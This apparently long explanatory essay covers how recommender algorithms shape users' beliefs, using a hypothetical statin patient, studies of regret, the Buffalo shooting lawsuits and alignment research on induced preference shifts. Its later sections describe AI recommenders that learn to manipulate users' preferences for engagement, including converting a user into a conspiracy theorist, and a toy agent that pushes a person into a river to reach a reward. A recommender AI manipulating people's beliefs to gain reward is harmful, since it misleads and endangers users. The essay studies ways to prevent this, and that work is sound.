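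The argument is sound, though it doesn't establish how large the effect is. Creators can also learn from the likes and shares they get in a chronological feed, so some of the alarming videos would exist without any ranking algorithm. To measure the algorithm's contribution, researchers would have to compare both what creators produce and what viewers see under different ranking rules.

### Experiments that leave a trace

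An experiment can also keep affecting the same user after it ends. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the platform boosted the reminder at most once per user and stopped the boosts after a week. Late-night use was about 14% higher in the treatment group during that week, and it was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Over those eight weeks, the share of recommended videos about games was also about 4% larger in the treatment group than in the control group, and the share about books was about 2% smaller.

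The researchers think the reminders revealed an existing interest in celebrities to the recommender, partly because categories whose videos often appeared alongside celebrity content gained the most, while viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change. But the effect implies that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the experiment, which is strikingly large for at most one boosted video. The researchers also can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people like the app more. I would want a replication before relying on the exact figures.

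A lasting trace like this rules out some study designs, such as giving each person one feed for two months and another for the next two so that everyone serves as their own comparison. The second feed would reflect what the system learned during the first, and the person would still hold any beliefs they had picked up. Platforms can also disturb a comparison by changing everyone's feed partway through, as Bagchi and colleagues found with Facebook's emergency measures in 2020.

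### Parallel worlds

One partial remedy is to randomise whole environments. In a parallel-world experiment, researchers divide users among several separate copies of a feed, and each copy ranks posts using only its own users' behaviour. Feedback between users then stays within one copy and counts as part of the effect being measured.

Gaffney and colleagues (2026) registered a plan for such an experiment in *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence*. They planned to study a news feed for the social network Bluesky from June to September 2026, with about 9,000 users in nine worlds. Three worlds rank posts by number of interactions. The other six rank them by interactions per view, three with light statistical smoothing and three with heavy smoothing. Differences between worlds with the same rule show how much a post's success depends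 on early luck, while differences between rules show the effect of the ranking, including its feedback.

Posts drop out of this feed within 48 hours, so the researchers can treat each hour's new posts, about 170 on average, as a fresh trial. Beliefs carry over from one day to the next, so if the outcome were what users believe about statins after a year, each world would in effect supply one result. With three worlds per rule, there are only 20 ways to divide the six worlds between the two rules. Even if every world under one rule ended up with more false beliefs than every world under the other, that result would happen by chance one time in ten.

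The plan also doesn't measure belief. It defines a post's quality by how often people interact with it in a chronological feed, so an appealing falsehood could count as high quality. The same creators supply posts to all nine worlds, so the design can't isolate the effect on creators that Clementson describes. Researchers would need worlds with separate creators, such as different countries or language communities, but these differ in many other ways.

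### What courts have done with such claims

Courts have to decide about individual people, usually without any of these experiments. The leading case on whether recommendations shaped someone's beliefs and actions is *Patterson v. Meta*, which arose from a racist mass shooting in May 2022, when a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' families sued Meta, YouTube's owner, Reddit and other companies, alleging that the platforms had radicalised the gunman by recommending racist and violent content (Knight Institute, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026).

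A trial judge let the lawsuit over the Buffalo mass shooting proceed in 2024, but an appeals court dismissed it in July 2025 by three votes to two. The majority relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs had argued that they were suing over addictive design, regardless of the content. The majority answered that they could not plausibly claim the gunman would have killed anyone if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* (2025).

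That counterfactual keeps the addictive design and changes the content. It supports the majority's view that the claim depended on content, but it doesn't test whether the recommender made a difference. To test that, one would keep the same racist posts on the platform and ask what he would have believed and done if the system had not recommended them to him.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal 4–3 on 23 November 2026, largely for a different reason. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had not identified specific addictive features in their claims against Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan. For the other companies, including Meta, YouTube and Reddit, the majority held that the shooting was not a reasonably foreseeable consequence of how they designed their platforms. The majority did not decide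 whether Section 230 protected these companies.

Foreseeability is a different test from the probability of necessity. A court can accept that a harm would not have happened without a company's conduct and still find the link too remote for liability. The majority took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and held that the gunman's actions were so extraordinary that they broke the causal chain. So the ruling doesn't settle whether recommendations changed his beliefs.

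Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, reports that Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the deciding vote. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged harmful, addictive design, but warned that liability would "sweep broadly" if a correlation between social media use and a type of harmful act were enough. Her concern resembles the problem with the statin figures, since an average difference between groups doesn't identify which individuals the platform affected. The three dissenters would have let some of the claims go forward so that the plaintiffs could try to prove them.

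The gunman's own account doesn't resolve the question either. According to the Associated Press' *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026), he said at a 2023 hearing that he had believed things he read on the internet and that hatred had driven him. Such direct testimony about belief is rare, but his doesn't show how the material reached him. State investigators had named 4chan and Reddit as particular influences, and a person can find extreme posts on a message board without any personalised recommendation.

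Plaintiffs who were users of the platforms have done better. The New York majority limited its ruling to cases where the platform allegedly harmed someone who then harmed others. In Los Angeles, a young woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for damage to her mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to overturn it, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. By contrast, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

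The patient would be suing over harm to himself, so the New York ruling wouldn't necessarily stop him. But he would be complaining that other people's videos misled him, which is closer to the kind of claim Section 230 blocks than a complaint about addictive design would be. His relative risk of 1.5 would also fall short of the threshold courts have often used. To make a stronger case, he would need the company's record of what it showed him and any experiments it had run on similar users. Plaintiffs usually get such records through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, but they don't reach discovery if a judge dismisses the case at the outset.

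## Asking users what they regret

Pharmacy records can show that the patient stopped taking his statin, but only he can say whether he regrets it. Researchers have asked users about regret and related things, such as what they want to see and how much they would have to be paid to give up an app. The answers mostly concern wasted time and unwanted content. None of the main studies asked users about decisions they had based on false beliefs.

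### The same evening

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, followed 17 Android users in the US for a week. A study app on each phone sampled periods when the screen was on. When a participant opened another app during a sampled period, the study app asked why and then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 p.m. it reminded participants to look through the day's screenshots and rate the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The sample covered 3,946 app sessions and about 183 hours.

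To work out what people had been doing, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, 34,313 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit. The model described each screenshot, then used that description and the previous four to assign the screenshot to one of seven categories, such as messaging, viewing recommended content or reading comments. On a test set, it agreed with the human coders' consensus 79.5% of the time, while the two coders agreed with each other 88% of the time. The researchers dropped X because its recommended and followed feeds often look identical in a screenshot.

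Participants regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended content more than those spent mainly on messages, searches or posts from accounts they followed. Reading comments was about as regrettable as viewing recommendations. The share of recommended content still predicted regret after the researchers accounted for which app participants used, why they opened it and how long the session lasted.

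Regret also varied a lot with participants' reasons for starting a session, and it was highest when they had no specific goal. Sessions started to browse social media averaged 3.95 on the regret scale. At least half of these scored 5 or more, but enough scored very low to pull the average just below the scale's midpoint of 4. Sessions started to communicate averaged 2.87 when participants did nothing else and only slightly more, 3.02, when they drifted into other activities.

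These results don't show that recommendations caused the regret. One participant said she was more likely to regret using Facebook when putting off other tasks than when taking a deliberate break, and procrastination may lead people both to scroll through recommendations and to regret the session. The study also had only 17 participants, ten of whom had a professional or doctoral degree. Participants could delete sessions before the researchers saw them, and they may have deleted some of the ones they regretted most. Recall error should be small, though, because participants rated each session within hours, with the screenshots at hand.

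Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, surveyed many more people, 6,644 in one survey and 3,864 in another, but relied on their memory of how they usually behave. They use "tolerance" to mean continuing with an item after realising that it isn't interesting. The surveys described situations such as speeding through a video or clicking on a product without buying it, and didn't use the word "tolerance". Respondents reported that tolerance repeatedly wasted their time, frustrated them and reduced their trust. Tolerance is a quick form of regret because it begins while the item is still on the screen.

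### Reports from volunteers

For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter and used it to report videos they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. The 37,380 volunteers submitted 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021.

According to Daily Dot, the reports came from 1,662 people, or 4.4% of those who installed the extension. The others may have had nothing to regret, or may have forgotten about the extension. Even a reliable rate for the volunteers wouldn't apply to YouTube users in general. People who install a tool called RegretsReporter, made by an organisation that has campaigned about YouTube's recommendations since 2019, are probably looking for bad videos.

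Mozilla's best-known figure is that 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. But recommendations also account for most viewing, so they would account for most regrets even if they were no worse than anything else. Tubefilter attributes this objection to the journalist Casey Newton. YouTube had put recommendations' share of watch time at 70% or more in 2018. If it was exactly 70% for Mozilla's volunteers, recommended viewing produced only about 5% more reports per hour than other viewing:

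(71 ÷ 70) ÷ (29 ÷ 30) ≈ 1.05

Mozilla also found that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. Both figures can be right, since people also reach videos through subscriptions and links. The 40% figure is more informative because it partly accounts for how much people watched through recommendations and through search. However, people who search for a video have a better idea of what they will get, and the volunteers knew that the project was about recommendations.

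Research assistants from the University of Exeter checked the reported videos against YouTube's rules. Based on their work, Mozilla estimates that 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. Misinformation, including about COVID-19, made up about a third of these, or roughly 4% of all reported videos.

Even those reports reveal little about false beliefs. One volunteer reported a video making an unfounded claim of voter fraud against the congresswoman Ilhan Omar, and complained of getting extreme right-wing channels despite mostly watching videos about wilderness survival. That volunteer didn't believe the claim, and anyone who did had no reason to report the video, so the method works worst for plausible misinformation.

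Mozilla also collected stories, and in some of the most serious ones a parent expressed regret rather than the viewer. One parent described a 10-year-old girl who had looked for dance videos, found videos promoting extreme dieting and begun to restrict what she ate and drank. A mother said her 13-year-old son had joined the alt-right, partly because of recommendations. Parents can notice changes that their children don't yet see as a problem, but they see little of what the feed showed.

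### What people say they want to see

Researchers can also survey people's stated preferences (what they say they want) and compare them with what they engage with. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the tweets and asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

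Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed, so for politics at least, time spent was a poor measure of what people said they wanted.

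Shuffling the tweets was a good precaution because participants couldn't easily give the answer they thought the researchers wanted about "the algorithm". But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and rating about twenty tweets one by one is quite unlike scrolling.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithmic feed. Most of that reduction came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The pool held only about twenty tweets, and users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them. The ratings also don't measure accuracy, because people can sincerely want to see more of something that misleads them.

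In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with users' broader values. In autumn 2024, 715 US users of X completed a survey based on a standard list of 19 personal values, including tradition, caring and hedonism. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the users' feeds, then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

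For each user, the study compared two rankings of the 19 values, one by importance to the user and one by how much the algorithm amplified them. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1 and opposite rankings −1. The average correlation was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found a very slight positive correlation for Republicans. By contrast, users' own values corresponded fairly well to those most common in posts from the accounts they followed, with a correlation of 0.30.

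Replies may explain part of the mismatch. Michael Bernstein, the paper's senior author, says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a sign that they want more. Likes and reposts matched users' values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. However, replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, or about 65 of the 961 events in the analysis, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

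Neither study asked whether people later regretted reading anything. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* comes closer. It compares an algorithm that recommends what people actually wanted to read with one that recommends what they ideally wanted to read. It reports that people were more likely to choose the first algorithm's recommendations and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. People's enjoyment of an article can therefore conflict with their judgement of it slightly later.

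### Putting a price on leaving

Economists often ask people for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate an app for, say, four weeks. To encourage honest answers, researchers can then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least the amount the person named, the person receives it and deactivates the app. Otherwise they keep the app and receive nothing. Naming a false amount can't get them a better deal and may get them a worse one, so they have less reason to give whatever answer sounds best.

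The price people demand to give up an app may still be a poor measure of how much it benefits them. In a 2018 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who had accepted payment to leave Facebook for four weeks used it less once they were free to return. The price people demand in advance may therefore partly reflect habit, or a poor guess about life without the app.

Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found another problem when they ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with US college students. The usual question assumes that everyone else stays on the app, and by that measure the apps made students better off. When the researchers also accounted for the harm of being the one left out, the apps made students worse off on average, and many active users would have preferred that the platforms did not exist.

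Suppose a student would have to be paid $40 to quit TikTok by herself but would pay $10 for everyone to quit. Her answers are consistent, because if she quit by herself she would miss what her friends are talking about. She also might not regret joining, because her friends were already there and joining may have been her best choice. Her answers reveal a problem with the platform that asking her about regret could miss, but they don't show whether anything on it misled her.

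### What the patient would have answered

During the six weeks when he was watching the statin videos, the patient would probably have seemed satisfied on all these measures.

| Source or method | When people answer | Patient's likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The same evening | 1 out of 7 for regret |
| Mozilla | When they recognise a video as regrettable | No report |
| Milli and colleagues | While reading each post | Wants more like it |
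| Epstein and colleagues | In a survey of values, with no questions about regret | A good match, if he values his health |
| *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* | Soon after reading | Time well spent |
| Payment to deactivate | Before leaving | A high price, because he thinks the videos protect him |

The psychology of regret suggests another reason he would be hard to detect. Guo and colleagues summarise research that separates regret about how someone made a decision from regret about how it turned out. People tend to regret a decision more if they find it hard to justify. An hour of aimless scrolling is hard to justify, but stopping a drug after watching forty videos about it can feel like careful research. Plausible misinformation makes the decision seem justified, so it may reduce regret about how the decision was made and leave only regret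 about the result, which depends on a bad outcome or a correction.

Asking later helps with this. The web version of Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* acknowledges that some regrets emerge only after weeks or months of recommendations. But a long delay causes other errors. People forget what they saw, and they are prone to hindsight bias: once they know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was and misremember what they used to think. After his heart attack, the patient might remember having doubted the videos all along, or blame himself for missing warning signs that weren't there. To correct for this, researchers need a record of what he believed before he knew the outcome.

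Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, could distort the comparison between types of regret. People are almost expected to say that they waste too much time on their phones, but it is embarrassing to admit that a stranger on the internet talked them out of taking their heart medicine. Even surveys that ask about both may therefore overstate regret about time and understate regret about false beliefs.

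### A study that would measure the missing regret

A better study would start before the false belief forms, because removing content may not undo its effect on people who have already absorbed it. Researchers could recruit video app users who had just received their first statin prescription and randomly assign them to one of two feeds. One group would keep its ordinary feed. The other would get the same feed with one-sided videos about statins ranked much lower, so the study would not show anyone extra misinformation.

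At the start and again after six weeks, participants would say how likely various claims were to be true, for example that statins cripple one user in three. A percentage records confidence as well as belief. Researchers can score each answer with

penalty = (stated probability − truth)²

where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Someone who gives the false claim an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.64, while someone who gives it 10% gets 0.01. If a bonus shrinks in proportion to the penalty, people do best on average by stating the probability they really believe. The list should include true claims about side effects too, because a person who has learned to doubt everything isn't well informed.

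University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a short experiment in which alternatives to engagement-based ranking made users' beliefs more accurate. A baseline survey in this kind of experiment can itself affect the result. Ye and colleagues found that judging whether a statement is true when first seeing it weakens the later effect of repetition, so the survey questions might partly protect participants from the videos' influence. Leaving out the first survey for a random half of each group would show how much difference it made.

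With participants' permission, researchers would track prescription refills for the next year instead of relying on participants to report missed doses. At the end, they would ask everyone whether they regretted their decision about the drug, give them all the same accurate information, and then ask about their beliefs and regret again. People who kept taking the statin should get the information too, since some of them may have had good reasons to stop. Another survey a month later would help distinguish lasting regret from a wish to agree with the researchers.

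The main result would be the difference

P(misled, stopped and regrets it | ordinary feed) − P(misled, stopped and regrets it | altered feed)

where "misled" means that the person thought the false claim probably true when they stopped. Participants wouldn't have to remember where they had heard the claim, because the random assignment would show how much the feed contributed on average, though not in any individual's case.

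Such a study would also need far fewer people if it asked everyone instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose that, among people who would normally see the videos, 3% of those given the ordinary feed are misled, stop taking the drug and regret it, compared with 1.5% of those given the altered feed. The earlier rule for comparing two percentages gives about 1,600 of these people per group. If only a tenth of new statin patients would normally see the videos, researchers would have to start with about 16,000 patients per group, plus extra to cover dropouts.

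The worst obstacle is ethical. By week six, the researchers would know that some participants held a dangerous false belief, and refill records would soon show that some had stopped taking a drug that protects their hearts. It would be indefensible to watch them for another ten months to see whether they regret it. An ethics committee would probably insist on telling these participants and their doctors, perhaps after the first missed refill. The researchers could ask about regret then, but they would be measuring regret about a month without the drug rather than a year.

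Consent is also difficult, because participants can't properly agree to the study without knowing that it is about misleading health videos, and knowing this may make them watch more sceptically than usual. The final step can also hurt people, since it is designed to produce regret in anyone who made a bad decision. For example, someone who has had a heart attack since watching the videos might learn from the survey that he could perhaps have avoided it.

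The researchers would need access to pharmacy records and a platform willing to change the feeds and identify who would have seen the videos. They would also need claims on which the evidence is settled, which rules out many of the questions people argue about. Some participants would reject the accurate information, and researchers should report them separately instead of counting them as having no regrets.

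A safer first version could study a low-stakes decision, such as whether to buy a popular but useless food supplement. The researchers could wait the full year and then refund the money. People would probably feel less strongly about a wasted $30 than about a heart attack, so the study wouldn't measure how common serious regrets are. But it could show whether people who learn that a feed misled them regret what they did, and whether they admit it.

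## Predicting and penalising belief shifts before deployment

A trial like that would have to leave some participants with a dangerous false belief. A company could avoid this by estimating how a new ranking would change its users before showing it to anyone. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this and tests it on simulated users. The method deals with preferences, so applying it to the patient's belief about statins takes extra steps.

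### A model of how users change

The method uses the records platforms already keep of which items each user saw and which one they chose. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on these records to estimate, from a user's history, what the user's preferences will be at the next step. A fixed formula, called the choice model, then turns those preferences into a probability that the user will choose each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones.

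As in matrix factorisation, a vector u represents the user's preferences, a vector x represents an item, and u · x is the item's value to the user. Leaving aside how common each type of item is on the list, the choice model is

probability of choosing x ∝ exp(β · (u · x))

where β sets how consistently the user picks the better item. If one of two items is worth one unit more than the other, a user with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

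Researchers have to assume a choice model because nobody observes preferences directly, and many combinations of preferences and habits could explain the same clicks. When Carroll and colleagues gave their network a somewhat inaccurate choice model, its estimates were still about as good as those of a benchmark that knew exactly how the users changed. A worse choice model also predicted users' choices less well, so a company could notice the problem by comparing the predictions with what users chose.

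To test a new ranking, the company gives the network a real user's history and has the ranking produce a list. The company then draws a simulated choice from the network's predicted probabilities, adds it to the history, and repeats the process. Many such runs show how the user's preferences are likely to change.

However, earlier rankings may already have changed the user's preferences. If the company started its forecast in the patient's sixth week of statin videos, it would use his new interests as the baseline. Carroll and colleagues therefore also describe how to infer a user's original preferences from later choices and simulate the whole period under a different ranking.

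### Three evaluations of the same items

A predicted change isn't necessarily bad, so the company needs something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues penalise departures from two baselines they consider reasonably safe, without trying to define which changes are good. The first is the user's initial preferences. The second is the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

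The new ranking is then trained to maximise the total over all steps of

E[ r(induced) + ν₁ · r(initial) + ν₂ · r(random) ]

Each r is the value of the item the user chose under the new ranking. The first r is the item's value to the user after that ranking has changed them, the second is its value to the user as they were at the start, and the third is its value to the user as they would have been after random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ were both 1 in the experiments.

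Ranking items by the sum of r(induced) and the values of r under the two baselines penalises distance from those baselines. Carroll and colleagues measure each distance as r(induced) minus r under that baseline. Subtracting a third of each distance from r(induced) leaves a third of the sum of the three values, which ranks items in the same order as the sum itself.

Suppose that after six weeks of alarming videos, the patient would value another one at 0.9. He would have valued it at 0.1 at the start and at 0.2 after six weeks of random videos, so the three values add up to 1.2. A football video that he would value at 0.5 in all three cases has a total of 1.5, so it ranks higher, even though he would now rather watch the alarming one.

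### What happened in simulation

Carroll and colleagues simulated users because checking the method required knowing the users' true preferences. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that would make the feed more rewarding for them, an idea taken from economics. The researchers also made users with certain preferences easier to predict than others, so that a recommender optimising for the long term would gain by changing users' preferences.

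The table shows results from the oracle case, in which training and scoring both used the simulated users' true behaviour. The scores are totals averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Whose preferences | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Short-sighted, with penalty | Far-sighted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
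| Randomly exposed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had induced and worst on the other two measures. It drove most users to the same preferences, while random recommendations left users' preferences more varied and moved them in the opposite direction. Adding the penalty raised the recommender's score, as judged by users' initial preferences, from −0.08 to 6.21.

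Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, which the paper describes as slight. By comparison, Kuaishou's new system raised time spent in its app by 0.54%. The loss of engagement might be smaller on a real platform, since the researchers designed this setting so that manipulation would increase engagement.

A real company wouldn't know how its users truly change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on users simulated by the learned network. The far-sighted recommender with a penalty scored 5.48 when judged by the preferences it induced and 5.61 when judged by users' initial preferences, nearly as good as in the oracle case.

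The learned network was less reliable as a warning system. It estimated that the far-sighted recommender without a penalty would score 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by randomly exposed ones, but the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, but a company using it to check a single new ranking might have seen two positive numbers and launched a harmful product.

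The training data also consisted of sequences of only ten choices. Simulating six weeks of the patient's feed would take thousands of steps, and small errors in the simulated history could build up.

### From preferences to beliefs

The penalty could miss the patient's problem. His legs ached before he saw the videos, so he would have been interested in statins and muscle pain from the start. If he would value the videos highly under all three sets of preferences, the penalty is small however wrong his belief becomes.

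A version for beliefs would need data on what people think is true. Clicks are not enough, because people also watch videos they don't believe. The company could regularly ask a sample of users factual questions and train a model to predict their answers from what they had seen. Carroll and colleagues expect that beliefs about the world also affect how real users' preferences change, and that capturing this might take much more, and more varied, data.

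Truth supplies a standard that preferences lack. If b is the probability a user gives to a claim, the squared-error score from the proposed statin study can be turned into a penalty on the feed:

λ · max(0, (b under the new feed − truth)² − (b under the baseline feed − truth)²)

where λ sets its weight. Suppose the patient would give the claim that statins cripple one user in three a 70% chance under the new feed and a 10% chance under the baseline. The difference in squared error is 0.49 − 0.01 = 0.48, so the new feed gets a penalty of 0.48λ. If a feed with good medical explanations would instead lower his estimate to 2%, it gets no penalty. Learning is also a change, and a penalty on every departure from the baseline would count against the good feed too.

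This approach could also detect harm from ten honest testimonies that mislead only in combination, because it measures the resulting belief rather than the accuracy of each video. But it works only for claims where the evidence is settled. It also needs a better baseline than random recommendations, because if most statin videos on the platform are alarming, a random selection will mislead people too.

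In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) study unintended changes to people's knowledge or beliefs more generally. For example, a household robot might rearrange the kitchen cupboards, and the owner would no longer know where anything is. They extend a method for avoiding physical side effects, such as broken vases, to also avoid some of these changes in certain cases. They consider the wider problem unsolved.

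### Rewarding a feed as if it had changed nobody

A company could instead give its recommender no credit for engagement that comes from changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to do this for "delicate state", which is anything that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

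In the patient's case, the causal diagram looks like this:

```
video shown ───────────────────► minutes watched ──► reward
     │                                  ▲
     └───── ✕ ───► his beliefs ─────────┘
```

A video can raise the reward directly, because the patient watches it, and indirectly, by changing his beliefs so that he watches more videos later. Path-specific training ignores the arrow marked ✕ when it calculates the reward. The video may still change his beliefs, but the system is not rewarded for that.

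In ordinary training, the system chooses an action a to maximise

E[ U(a, Z(a)) ]

where U is the total reward and Z(a) is the user's beliefs after that action. In path-specific training, it maximises

E[ U(a, Z(ā)) ]

where ā is a default action, such as showing a random video. The rest of the calculation uses the real action, but the beliefs are those the user would have had under the default.

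In the earlier conversion example, path-specific training would score the steps after a conversion as if the user hadn't converted. Sensational items would then earn 0.3 each and neutral ones 0.5, however many steps ahead the system planned.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a simulated agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route. The long route earns a reward of 1, and the short route earns 10 if the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent takes the long route, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short route. Similarly, a path-specific recommender would gain nothing by frightening the patient. But if a neighbour had already frightened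 him, it could still increase its reward by showing him alarming videos.

No experiment on real people can measure this reward over more than one step without further assumptions. Measuring it would require the viewing time of a patient who had seen the videos but had the beliefs of a patient who hadn't seen them. The company would have to simulate such a patient, so errors in the user model would carry over into the reward.

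Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate. They compared three ways of estimating what those interests would have been without the system's influence: simulating random recommendations, applying a simple rule for how interests change, and keeping the initial interests fixed. All three reduced the change in interests without much loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to training time.

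The simulated users' interests still drifted, however, because they became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed them. Removing the incentive is enough only if the user's beliefs or interests are stable, meaning that influence without that incentive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. The patient's belief about statins probably wasn't stable, since he had heard little about them before the videos.

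### Why a short horizon is not enough

A simpler way to weaken the incentive is to train the system to look only a few steps ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why this works for some kinds of influence but not others.

In one of their examples, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gives 100. If not showing him any gives 0, the total reward from converting him equals that after two steps and exceeds it after three. A recommender that looks only one step ahead would not show him any.

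Clickbait increases engagement at first but teaches users to distrust the recommendations, so they engage less later. A system that optimises engagement only one step ahead always shows clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

| Approach | What it discourages | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Influence that takes many steps or pays off late | Clickbait and other quick influence; accidental drift |
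| Path-specific objective | Changing beliefs to gain reward, over any horizon | Accidental drift; exploiting beliefs that someone else caused; influence through anything missing from the diagram |
| Penalty on induced preferences | Items that the user would have valued much less under the baselines | False beliefs from items the user would always have liked; changes that earn more than the penalty costs |

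The penalty leaves some incentive to change users because engagement under the induced preferences still counts towards the total. Counting only the value under the preferences users would have after random exposure would bring the method close to a path-specific objective.

### Which version of the user should decide?

Before Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he never wants the recommender to show them to him, even if he were to become a believer. Once he believes in them, he always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences should count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful.

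| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The system can gain by making the user easier to please |
| The user at each moment, looking one step ahead | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays |
| The user at the end, looking back | The system can gain by winning the user over before the end |
| The user at the start | The system may prevent the user from changing their mind |
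| The user as they would have become without the system | The system can't help the user do better than that |
| The user at each moment, but only if the system has no effect on how they change | The system may have to do nothing |
| One version that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that version |
| Every version, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | The system may have to do nothing |

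Relying on the user's initial judgement can trap people in their old beliefs, though it may seem the safest choice. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the company recorded his preferences, the best policy by those preferences would be to keep him one, and to convert him again if he later lost interest.

Following people's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

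Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics can't show which influence is legitimate. If Bob had come to love piano lessons he hated at first, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be exactly the same, but many people would approve of the recommender's influence.

Facts can help evaluate changes in beliefs. The patient's beliefs about how often statins cripple people differ before and after the videos, so at least one of them must be wrong. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of evaluating everything as the user would if their beliefs were correct. The company would then judge the feed by what the patient would think of it if he knew the true risks.

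Some hard choices remain. Two well-informed patients could agree on the risks of statins and still disagree about whether to take one, because one minds aching legs more. A recommender that pushed both towards the same decision would be influencing their preferences, which the facts about statins wouldn't justify. The designers would also have to decide which sources establish the truth and which questions are still open.

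### How far to trust simulated users

All these methods depend on a model of how people change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes two ways to get one. Researchers can borrow a model from psychology or from the study of how opinions spread, or learn one from data, as Carroll and colleagues did in 2022. A borrowed model includes its inventors' assumptions, while a learned one may be unreliable for feeds unlike those in its training data.

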